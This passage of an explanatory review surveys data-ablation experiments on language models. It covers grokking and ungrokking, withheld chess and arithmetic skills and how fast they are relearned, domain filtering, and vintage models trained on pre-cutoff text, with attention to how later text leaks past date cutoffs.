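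total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here α is the strength of the weight decay. A circuit that stores answers needs larger parameters as the number of answers grows, while a circuit that applies a rule needs the same parameters for ten equations as for ten thousand. The critical dataset size is the point above which the storing circuit needs larger parameters than the rule circuit. Above that size, training first finds the storing circuit, because it is quicker to learn, and then gradually replaces it with the rule circuit.

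To test this, the researchers trained some models on random answers, which a model can only memorize. As the dataset grew, these models needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, while models that had learned the rule did not.

Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular addition use trigonometric functions, in effect placing the numbers around a circle and adding them by rotation. The circuit that does this grows smoothly during training, while accuracy on withheld equations stays low and then jumps. Measuring the circuit can therefore reveal learning before accuracy improves.

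Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible equations. Varma and colleagues trained 200 models, each on 1,500 to 2,050 of these equations (about 12% to 16%), a range they estimated to be slightly above the critical size. At least six models ended with intermediate accuracy on withheld equations, including one that scored 83%. Under the theory, such scores come from a mixture of the two circuits, so a partial score doesn't necessarily mean the model learned a partial rule.

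The theory also predicts that the change can be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained models on the full table until they scored 100%, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining equations fell to nearly zero, even though the researchers had added no new examples. The threshold was about the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. They called this reversal ungrokking and found it in other arithmetic tasks too.

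This account is incomplete because networks can also grok without weight decay, only more slowly. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also reports that a model trained without weight decay stopped generalizing after about 10 million steps, even though its dataset hadn't changed. More data doesn't always speed up learning, either. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) cites experiments on parity (whether a count is odd or even) in which models generalized from a smaller dataset but failed to learn a larger one in the time allowed. Varma and colleagues also caution that a language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, so it may have no single critical size.

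### Losing a rule during ordinary training

Language models can lose a rule during a single training run, even when the data doesn't change. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models of 11.5 million parameters and tested whether they matched a pronoun to a name. After "Sue cried because", a model passed if it gave "she" a higher probability than "he". One model trained on web text scored 94% by step 925 and close to zero by step 3,500.

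The model still did well on "Tom cried because", where the name and the general preference for "he" agree. It had kept the sentence pattern, but the preference for the more common pronoun now overrode the name. To track this, Li and Sreedhar computed a margin, the average of log P(she) − log P(he) after girls' names. A positive margin means that the model favors "she", which matches the name. In both web runs where the measure was reliable, the margin crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy.

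The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in which girls' names and "she" often appear close together, but in none of the runs on web text. Because the two collections differ in many other ways, the researchers then edited the stories, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. The rule disappeared in all three runs when they changed all of these pronouns, but survived in all three runs when they changed 44%, which left about equal evidence for each pronoun. A similar edit to "a" and "an" lowered accuracy from 96% to 67% when they changed half the examples, and to zero when they changed all of them.

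These edits, like Nadkarni and colleagues' pronoun swaps, both removed evidence for a rule and added evidence against it. Li and Sreedhar suggest that filtering could eliminate a rare rule by making its examples rarer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also note that the 44% edit, the closest to ordinary removal, left the pronoun rule in place.

Adding evidence was less effective. The researchers trained new models on web text with extra sentences that linked girls' names to "she", at up to three times the rate found in the stories. None recovered the rule in a way that passed the study's controls. Li and Sreedhar conclude that a rule is easier to destroy than to restore. But they destroyed the rule in one collection of text and tried to restore it in another, and the added sentences used different names from those in the test, so the study's design may explain part of the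 difference.

The same rise and fall appeared in the smaller public Pythia models, but not in the version with 410 million parameters. As with the single passages in Speck and Shepard's experiment, testing only at the end of training would not show that the smaller models had ever learned the rule.

### Withholding every combination of 5 and 7

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) used withheld combinations to compare models of different sizes. They trained models on single-digit addition and subtraction, one character at a time, and left out the four of 200 possible problems that combined 5 with 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). Both digits still appeared in many other problems.

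The researchers trained three single-layer models and one six-layer model for 30,000 steps each. They gave every model ten attempts at each withheld problem. In a separate experiment, they trained models of the same designs on 50 statements about capital cities, which a model can only memorize.

| Model | Parameters (arithmetic) | All arithmetic problems | Withheld problems | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
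| Smallest | 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| Second | 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Third | 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| Six-layer | 10.63 million | 98% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The smallest model solved every withheld problem and the others solved none, but this made a difference of only two points in the overall scores. Barron and White argue that the smallest model had too little capacity to store every answer and so had to find structure in the problems, while the larger models could memorize the answers.

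The evidence for this explanation is limited. The researchers reported each model's best result during training, chosen partly by its score on the withheld problems, which favors any model that succeeds even briefly. They also didn't report how much results varied between random seeds. The second model got a few of the withheld sums right early in training but later got them wrong, so timing may matter as well as size.

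The six-layer model also trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others' starting rate. Barron and White later trained it for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, and it still solved none of the withheld problems. But they lowered the learning rate another tenfold for that run, so the run is a weak test of whether longer training would help.

Large models don't always memorize in this way. Power and colleagues' transformer was about 20 times the size of the third model here, and it learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. Barron and White kept 98% of their table, but that was only 196 problems. Varma and colleagues point out that when a task has few possible inputs, even the full set may be too small for a rule to be more efficient than storing the answers. The number of examples may therefore matter more than the fraction kept.

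When Barron and White trained models on arithmetic and capital cities together, none solved the withheld problems. They take this to mean that memorizing facts suppresses rule learning. For the smallest model, a lack of capacity is a simpler explanation, because it had not learned the problems in its training data. Its accuracy on them fell to 31% for addition and 39% for subtraction.

The smallest model mostly failed on problems with larger numbers. When a problem included at least one number from 10 to 19, and none higher, the model got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. It had never seen a two-digit number as an input, so the unfamiliar format may have caused some of these failures. Barron and White conclude that the model could fill gaps among the problems it knew but had not learned a general procedure for arithmetic.

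## A chess skill withheld and returned

Most of the experiments so far focused on how well a model performs, how it reaches its answers, or how fast it learns. Marosi and Antal measured all three for one chess skill, answering a check. They withheld examples of the skill from some models, compared these models with others trained on those examples, and then returned the examples to see how quickly the skill appeared. They conclude that a model's general progress on the rest of its data substitutes for the missing examples.

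A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. The player must end the attack on the next move by moving the king, capturing the attacker or putting a piece in between. Chess suits an ablation because a simple program can identify every check and every legal reply, whereas the grammar experiments had to rely on less dependable parsers.

### What the researchers withheld

The chess models had 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters and trained on games from the website Lichess. The input is only a list of moves, with one token per move, so a model has to infer where the pieces stand.

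The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions. The researchers kept a fraction f of the replies to check as training targets and masked the rest, a method they call target thinning. Below, "taught" models trained on all of these replies (f = 1), and "untaught" models trained on none (f = 0).

The researchers compared models at equal background loss, which is the average prediction error on held-out moves made when the player is not in check. This separates the effect of the missing replies from the effects of a larger model or longer training. When background loss drops from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the typical probability a model gives to the move actually played rises from about 6% to 16%.

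The main score, competence, is the probability a model gives to legal replies as a share of the total it gives to legal replies and moves that leave the king under attack. Models with 9.7 million parameters trained on a tenth of the replies needed a background loss 0.40 nats lower than taught models did to reach 70% competence. The random-removal control had no such delay. The researchers also tried keeping every reply at a tenth of its usual weight in the loss. This had almost exactly the same effect as keeping a tenth of the replies at full weight, so the delay depended on the total training signal.

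Masked replies stay visible to the model, so it could still learn from them. To rule this out, the researchers trained other models only on games in which nobody gives check. These make up about 9% of all games and average 43 moves, compared with 70 for the others, so the two sets of games differ in more than checks.

The researchers also removed enough games with checks to leave the same share of replies as masking did. This delay in learning the skill was 78% to 87% as long as the delay from masking. If reading the masked replies had helped the models much, masking should have caused the shorter delay.

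### How large the deficit is

Marosi and Antal predict how much masking lowers competence by treating a model's prediction as a weighted average of the moves in similar training positions. The replies to check have weight f, and the rest of the training data has weight t, which they call corpus support. If t is 0.15, the rest of the data contributes about as much as 15% of the replies would.

The replies in the games are always legal, so only the rest of the data can lead a model toward moves that leave the king under attack. Under these assumptions, the odds of a legal reply rise in a straight line as f increases:

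odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Dividing by the taught model's odds and taking the logarithm gives the shift in log odds:

log odds(f) − log odds(1) = ln((f + t) / (1 + t)), where t / (1 + t) = odds(0) / odds(1)

The researchers calculated t from one taught and one untaught model at the same background loss. They could then predict the deficit for any fraction in between without fitting the formula to the thinned models.

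In a hypothetical position, a taught model gives legal replies a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The table shows the predicted effect of thinning for two values of t close to those the researchers measured, at background losses of 2.8 and 1.85 nats.

| | Earlier in training (t = 0.15) | Later in training (t = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in log odds with a tenth of the replies | −1.53 | −2.18 |
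| Odds of a legal reply with a tenth of the replies | 1.96 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |
| Probability with a tenth of the replies | 66% | just over 50% |
| Probability with no replies | 54% | 12% |

These figures apply to a single position. Competence across all test positions shifts by only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much, because the model is almost certain about some of them, and even a large change in log odds barely changes a probability near 100%.

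The predictions were accurate for chess. The typical error was 0.039 in log odds for 15 thinned models of 9.7 million parameters, and 0.089 for four models of 64 million parameters. Assuming that the rest of the data contributed nothing would have given errors of 0.92 and 1.59. But the accuracy depends on using one average value of t. When the researchers calculated a separate value for each position, which is closer to how they derived the formula, the errors rose to 0.20 and 0.32. The formula may therefore summarize the overall effect well without accurately describing what happens at each position.

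The deficit widens during training because t falls. Between 2.8 and 1.85 nats, the taught model's odds of a legal reply grew fivefold, while the untaught model's grew 1.5-fold. This is probably because a model with a better grasp of the board learns more from each reply to check, and the untaught model has no replies to learn from. Between 2.6 and 1.8 nats, the deficit grew by 0.22 in log odds for models trained with 30% of the replies and by 1.39 for models trained with none.

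Model size mattered much less. Keeping a tenth of the replies delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats at competence levels of 70% and above, and this delay showed almost no trend across models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters.

### Where the formula fails

The researchers tested the same formula on six other skills in models with 9.7 million parameters. The skills came from the board game Othello, a text notation for molecules called SMILES, sequences of nested brackets, and ordinary web text. The table gives the formula's typical error in log odds, first without fitting and then after the researchers adjusted two numbers at each background loss to match the thinned models.

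| Skill | Error without fitting | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a check (chess) | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Matching a verb to its subject (web text) | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Playing the only legal move (Othello) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Closing a branch (molecules) | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Passing when no move is legal (Othello) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Closing a ring (molecules) | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Closing a nearby bracket (nested brackets) | 1.71 | 0.39 |

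An error of 1.71 means the predicted odds were off by a factor of more than five. The formula underestimated the deficit for four of the six other skills and overestimated it for two.

It did better on an eighth skill, naming the capitals of countries, in models with 7 billion parameters. For models that kept 30% of the examples, the error was 0.14, less than half the difference between the two random seeds. The test covered only that fraction, and the result was weaker late in training. In one seed, the error at the lowest background losses was 0.25, and assuming that the rest of the data contributed nothing would have given a smaller error.

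Without fitting, the formula therefore worked for two of the eight skills. With two adjustable numbers at each background loss, it describes the other results more than it predicts them. The delays were still fairly regular. The researchers measured them for six web-text skills in models of up to 1 billion parameters and used those measurements to predict the delays in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 nats.

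### What an untaught model does in check

The untaught model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the taught model. But when there were at least two legal replies, the one the untaught model rated most probable matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the taught model and 30% for a random choice. The untaught model had learned to choose well among legal replies, but not to rule out illegal ones.

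This ability did not come from reading masked replies, because models trained on games without a check also had it. At the first check of a held-out game, the legal reply they rated most likely matched the move played 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for taught models. Always picking the legal reply that is most common in general would match about 40% of the time.

A strong move is often strong whether or not the king is in check, so this result doesn't show that the models took the check into account. The researchers tested this more directly with pairs of boards. In each pair, the same piece stands on the same square and has the same two moves available, A and B, but only A ends the check on the first board and only B ends it on the second. A model passes a pair only if it chooses correctly on both boards, so a model that always prefers A fails. Choosing between A and B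 at random on each board would pass 25% of pairs.

| Parameters | Pairs passed after training on games without a check | Pairs passed by the taught model |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 65% | 93% |
| 24 million | 70% | 96% |
| 64 million | 75% | 97% |
| 163 million | 78% | 97% |

The test used 18,701 pairs, but these came from only 1,162 games. With each game used at most once, the models trained without checks passed 57% to 72% of the pairs, so they had learned something about which moves protect a king without ever seeing a king in check.

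However, the models had not learned a general rule that a reply must end the check. The researchers trained the smallest of these models on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight. A knight jumps over other pieces, so a player can't block its check and has to capture it or move the king. On new knight checks, the probability of a legal reply rose from 57% to 90%. On checks where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39% to 35%, the same drop as after training on 3,072 ordinary moves. Training the model on 3,072 blocks instead raised the probability to 89% on the blocking positions but did not improve it on knight checks.

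If the model had only needed to learn that a check restricts the available moves, either set of examples should have helped with both kinds of check. The evidence for this failure is limited because it comes from one training run per set of examples and only 92 blocking positions. Training on knight checks also raised the probability of a legal reply from 44% to 58% in positions where a block was one of several legal replies, probably because the player could also move the king or capture the attacker.

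### How many examples the skill needs

To measure learning speed, the researchers returned the masked replies to untaught models and continued training until the models put 60% of their total probability on legal replies. The acquisition cost is the number of tokens this took, as a percentage of the tokens that a new model of the same size needs to reach 60% from scratch. The results for 64 million parameters show how quickly the cost fell as the untaught model improved:

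| Training before the return | Background loss | Probability of a legal reply before the return | Training steps to reach 60% | Acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 million tokens | 2.21 nats | 28% | 91 | 10.9% |
| 193 million tokens | 1.88 nats | 36% | 7.5 | 0.9% |
| 644 million tokens | 1.62 nats | 44% | 2.1 | 0.25% |

Across the main runs, which covered four model sizes, the training required was between 0.10% and 0.78% for the most advanced untaught models. These percentages are small, but each training step contains many examples. The two steps in the last row covered about 275,000 tokens, which would include roughly 19,000 replies to check.

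The researchers also ran 50 preparatory steps before each of these returns because their saved models lacked the optimizer state. These steps did not train the models on replies to check. Including them raises the total extra training to between 3.1% and 7.5%, but the lower range better reflects how much data with the returned replies the models needed.

The 60% target was also well below full skill, since taught models with 64 million parameters put about 91% of their probability on legal replies at the first check of a game.

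In the last row of the table, the returned replies mainly taught the model to stop ignoring checks, the part of the skill that the path tests had found missing. Within eight steps, the probability on moves that ignored the check fell from 48% to 14%, while the probability on legal king moves rose from 20% to 47%. The model's ranking of the legal replies hardly changed.

### A rule of equal difficulty

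A model that already knows chess might learn anything about chess positions faster than a new model would. To test whether the head start was specific to answering checks, Marosi and Antal created a control rule by shuffling the names of the moves once and applying the same shuffle to every reply to check, so that one move always stood for another. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same amount of data to learn either rule. The untaught models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the shuffled rule as the real one.

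The most advanced untaught model of 9.7 million parameters learned the real rule with about 0.8% of the training needed from scratch. The shuffled rule took about 12.7 times as many tokens, or about 10% of training from scratch. General knowledge of chess therefore reduced the training needed to learn even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten.

Some of that second saving may come from the untaught model being slower to learn the shuffled rule. It already favors sensible moves in check, and the shuffled labels contradict these preferences, so it has to unlearn them first. A new model has no such preferences. The control shows that the head start favors the real rule, but it can't separate knowledge that helps with the real rule from habits that interfere with the shuffled one.

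The parameter change that completed the skill was small and could be moved between stages of training. The researchers isolated the change caused by the returned replies and added it to other saved stages of the same training run, without further training. In the models with 64 million parameters, a change equal to 1.5% of the size of the parameters raised the probability of a legal reply to 58–65% at every later stage. The equivalent change for the shuffled rule worked at the stage where they had computed it but lost most of its effect at later ones. This suggests that the untaught models had already learned most of what the real rule required, in a form that stayed stable as training continued.

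### Predicting the acquisition cost

An untaught model's score was a poor predictor of how quickly it would learn the skill. Among models that scored near the bottom, the higher-scoring model of a pair learned faster only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Background loss correctly predicted which model would learn faster in 77% of pairs.

The best predictor, at 85%, was a taught model's score at the same background loss. If the taught model scored well above the target, the untaught model usually needed few examples to reach it. Each unit of log odds above the target cut the number of examples needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules. Two models that both fail a test can therefore need very different numbers of examples to pass it.

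When the examples were returned early, the untaught model still needed more general training to learn the skill, even with all the examples available. If its background loss was still too high for a taught model to have reached the target, it usually reached the target only after that loss had fallen to about the level where taught models do.

### Models that once had the skill

Fast learning after the withheld examples are returned could also mean that a model already had the skill but didn't show it. To see what that would look like, the researchers suppressed the skill in models that had been taught it, using four methods. Two methods continued training without replies to check, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. The other two used unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what a model has learned. One of these raised the model's loss on replies to check,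 and the other disrupted its internal representation of positions in check.

When all the replies returned, untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach 60% as models that had once had the skill, counting from the same starting probability of a legal reply. When only a tenth of the replies returned, 5 of 13 untaught models reached 60%, compared with 51 of 52 models that had once had the skill. Of those 51, 26 had already reached 60% when the replies returned, because the preparatory steps had revived the skill.

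Models that had unlearned the skill by the first method returned to 81% to 91% competence within 12 steps of training that included no replies to check. Untaught models improved by less than 3 percentage points. The unlearning had therefore mostly hidden the skill, while the untaught models had a head start on it but still needed examples.

The size of this difference depended on how thoroughly the researchers had suppressed the skill. For closing rings in molecules, untaught models needed 4 to 11 times as much data as the others. For subject–verb agreement in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but this comparison is less informative because the suppression methods had not brought the models down to the untaught level.

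Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies needed a quarter as much training after the replies were returned as models that had trained on none. A filter that misses a few percent of the examples can therefore make a model seem to learn much faster from general knowledge than it does.

### Capitals and Rust

The researchers repeated the experiment with two kinds of text in models of 7 billion parameters. In the first test, they masked the names of capital cities and returned them at six stages of training. They then measured how many tokens a model needed to give the correct capital an average probability of 20% among 102 possible answers. When the names were returned at the last three stages, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch in one run, and 22%, 12% and 1.1% in a second run with a different seed. When the names were returned at the three earlier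 stages, neither model reached 20% before the researchers stopped, after about 36% of the tokens needed from scratch.

The head start must have come from text that still linked countries to their capitals. The researchers masked a capital only when it appeared within 128 tokens after its country, so the models still trained to predict the country in phrases like "Paris, France". They could also read the masked capitals as context. When the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, models starting from the final stage needed 12 times as much data to learn the false pairs as the true ones, while models starting from scratch needed only 1.3 times as much. This fits the idea that the untaught models had already learned many of the true pairs in another form.

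In the second test, the researchers cut documents about the programming language Rust to 3% of the usual amount. A model trained on this filtered data predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on all the documents. They then continued training the first model on unfiltered text and counted the tokens it needed to match the second model's accuracy. They expressed this count as a percentage of the tokens the second model had needed to reach that accuracy from scratch.

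| Share of the accuracy gap closed | Tokens needed after the return | Rust tokens needed, including those the filter missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 13% | 18% |

The last column changes the result considerably, because the filter had left about 259,000 tokens of Rust in the training data, and these alone account for most of the 28%. The low figures in the middle column therefore don't show how little Rust a model needs in total.

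The ability to write Rust returned much more slowly than the ability to predict its terms. The researchers asked both models to complete 212 functions and checked how often the code compiled, meaning that it could be turned into a program. At the start, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 40 million tokens, the filtered model had closed three quarters of the gap in term-prediction accuracy, but its compile rate was still 17% after 63 million and 20% after 126 million. It reached 37%, close to the unfiltered model's 41%, only after 500 million tokens. This was a single training run, but measuring only term prediction would have made the recovery seem far quicker than it was for writing code.

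Tests with smaller models also give less support to the idea that recovery takes less training as models improve. The researchers removed documents about astronomy, about Rust or in Chinese from the training data of 12 models with 20 to 300 million parameters. Eleven of the models later closed half of the accuracy gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the domain tokens that a model needs when trained from scratch, but this percentage did not fall as model size increased.

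### What general progress can replace

In chess, models with more general knowledge needed fewer examples, but they still needed some. The untaught models kept improving at chess in general, but at every background loss below 2.2 nats they put between 46% and 50% of their probability on moves that ignore the check. They didn't learn to rule out these moves until the researchers returned the withheld replies. Marosi and Antal describe general knowledge substituting for examples, but here it did so only partly.

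This also explains how the deficit can widen while the training needed to acquire the skill falls. As a model improves, it learns more from each example, so it loses more when the examples are missing and catches up faster when they return. Rathi and Radford had found both trends when they filtered medical text, and Marosi and Antal argue that their own relations explain them.

Whether recovery takes less training also depends on the target. The chess models had to reach a fixed score, which becomes easier relative to a taught model's performance as both models improve. Matching the taught model is harder because its lead keeps growing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used this harder target in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They found that larger models learned faster per step but needed more tokens to catch up because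 they started further behind.

Some of the knowledge that helped was also too specific to call "general." Even when a king is not in check, a player may not make a move that exposes it to attack, such as moving a piece that shields it. Positions where this rule forbids a move teach something very close to the withheld skill. When the researchers masked the moves in these positions as well, corpus support fell by 63%. Masking random groups making up 29% and 16% of all positions reduced it by 33% and 19%, so the related positions contributed far more than average ones. Much of the chess models' head start came from closely related examples of king safety, and all of it came from chess. The experiments did not test whether progress on unrelated text would have helped a model respond to a check.

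## Models trained only on text from before a date

Marosi and Antal could use a simple program to find every reply they needed to check, but no program can find every description of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The idea appears in textbooks, obituaries and novels, often without its name. A date cutoff avoids the search because Einstein completed the theory in 1915, so earlier text contains no description of it in any wording, provided the text is dated correctly.

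The cutoff keeps much of the indirect evidence that scientists of the time could have used, but it removes everything written since, including computer programs and modern slang. A model trained only on historical text, which researchers call a vintage model, therefore differs from a modern one in many ways.

### talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose this cutoff because works that old are out of copyright in the United States. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026) dates the public release to April 27 and calls talkie the largest model of its kind to date.

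For comparison, the researchers trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. This swaps one corpus for another, so it isn't quite a data ablation, which would compare a model trained on text from before 1931 with one trained on the same text plus later text.

On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests, though it did about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Many of the knowledge questions were anachronistic, meaning that nobody in 1930 could have answered them. Removing these questions roughly halved the gap in knowledge, so the rest of that gap must have another explanation.

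The researchers also tested whether vintage models could write programs in Python, a language that dates from decades after the cutoff. They gave pairs of vintage and modern models short exercises from a test called HumanEval, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted an exercise as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models solved far fewer exercises than the modern ones, but they improved slowly as the computation used to train them increased.

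Every correct solution was either one simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small edit to a program in the prompt. In one exercise, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. talkie wrote the decoder by copying this function and changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

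It may, but talkie had 100 attempts, and a model that made the right edit only 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of making it at least once. It would help to know how often talkie changed the sign and how often it made useless edits, such as changing the 5 to a 6. The prompt also included examples of Python, so the test measures how well a model trained on old text can learn from a few examples, not whether it can work out programming from old text alone.

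Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. The talkie-lm download page listed no such model in June, and Liu's October 2026 paper, *Lüshi-1840*, does not include one among the vintage models it describes.

### What else changes with the date

The amount of training doesn't explain the rest of talkie's deficit, because two models with the same architecture and training compute are trained on about the same number of tokens. The amount of training matters more in other comparisons. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had only 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, and went through them about 2.6 times. Developers can collect more web text, but the supply of text from before 1913 is fixed.

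Scanning errors probably explain part of the deficit. Text from 1930 has to be scanned from paper and converted into characters by software. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, this turned "emerald green" into "e^merald ^reen". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which exposes the model to information from after the cutoff.

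The subjects and style of the text differ too. Luo and colleagues separated these two effects using HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short passage. First they kept only passages on timeless activities such as cooking and fishing. Then they had a modern language model rewrite passages from this set in 1800s prose.

| Model | Original test | Timeless topics | Rewritten in old prose |
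|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |

Changing the topics made little difference, but changing the style cut GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM from 12 points to about one. Most of TypewriterLM's deficit came from unfamiliar prose, so the original scores alone overstate how much worse it reasons about everyday situations. The rewritten set had only 2,048 passages, compared with 5,362 on timeless topics, so differences between the passages may account for some of the change.

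Turning a vintage model into a chatbot introduces another difference. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one modern Claude model to grade talkie's replies and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting each training answer to words from the historical passage it was based on and a short list of common function words. They still used modern models to write some of the questions and to select examples.

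A random-removal control would match only the amount of text lost, so it couldn't separate these effects. A closer control would use later text with the same scanning errors and the same mix of books, newspapers and patents.

### How later text gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. Its developers had filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leakage can come from a modern document with the wrong date or an old book with a modern introduction or footnotes.

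Luo and colleagues tested for leakage with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test measured surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. For the vintage models, the surprisal of event descriptions began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it remained fairly flat. This suggests that the cutoffs broadly worked, but a few events could have leaked without noticeably changing the average.

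The other test asked each model to explain an event and give its year. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong. The models in the table include TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, and GPT-1900, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900.

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
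|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, tuned | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie, before tuning | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, tuned | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's score of zero after the cutoff is not evidence of clean data, because the model also recalled almost nothing from before it. A low score after the cutoff is useful evidence only if the model is good at recalling its training data. Even then, the test can miss leaks. When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, talkie scored 0.0% after the cutoff, although its developers had already found that its output showed knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency.

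The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library catalog dated by the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the filter if the journal's first volume had appeared before 1913.

Liu had no publication dates to rely on, because open collections of old Chinese books don't record them. For a planned cutoff of 1840, Liu first dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus was mostly text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material mixed in. When the model was given a list of Qing dynasty reign names up to the one current in 1840, its top guess was the start of the next name, which came into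 use in 1851.

Liu then had a language model classify most of the books by date and wrote rules to delete passages with late names and phrases. Searching for the same names and phrases could show only that the rules had run, so Liu also searched for signs of late text that the rules didn't use. The second search found at least four whole books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

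To test the new model, Lüshi-1840, Liu measured its surprisal on official annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911. Some years may be harder to predict for any model, so Liu divided by the surprisal of a modern reference model:

rise = [h(after) / h_ref(after)] ÷ [h(before) / h_ref(before)]

h is the vintage model's average surprisal per character, and h_ref is the reference model's. "Before" covers events up to 1820, and "after" covers events later than 1840. A rise of 1 means later events are no harder for the vintage model to predict, relative to the reference model, than earlier ones. Lüshi-1840 scored 1.38, while four modern models scored between 0.99 and 1.01. But a small model trained on the annals themselves scored 1.09, so a rise above 1 doesn't by itself prove that a model wasn't trained on later text.

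Liu's strongest evidence is an experiment much closer to an ablation. Liu trained a smaller model on the 1840 corpus and another on the same corpus plus 2.7% more text, mostly court records of later reigns and other late books. The first model scored 1.33 and the second 1.16. Their surprisal differed by at most 2% in each decade through the 1810s, then began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records begin. Scanning errors, style and subject can't explain much of this difference, because the two models shared nearly all their training text.

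The result also shows that the effective cutoff was closer to 1820 than to 1840. Court chronicles supplied much of the corpus's recent history, and it was 1856 before officials compiled those for the reign that began in 1821. A date cutoff removes much of what people wrote about the years just before it, because they wrote it after the cutoff.

None of the surprisal tests detected the late material that Liu found by searching the corpus. A few pages on relativity in a misdated journal would hardly change average surprisal, but they could ruin a test of whether a model can discover relativity. Researchers who run such a test need to search the corpus for the discovery itself.

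### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article about a feature in *Nature*, that Hassabis sees this as a test of general AI. Einstein worked on the theory for about seven years, so a corpus that ends in 1911 could contain some of his early steps, which would make the task easier than it might seem.

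An early attempt at a similar test used Hla's Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on pre-1900 text. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and tested whether it would arrive at quantum mechanics or relativity. In one answer, it described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and Zhang reports that it usually imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

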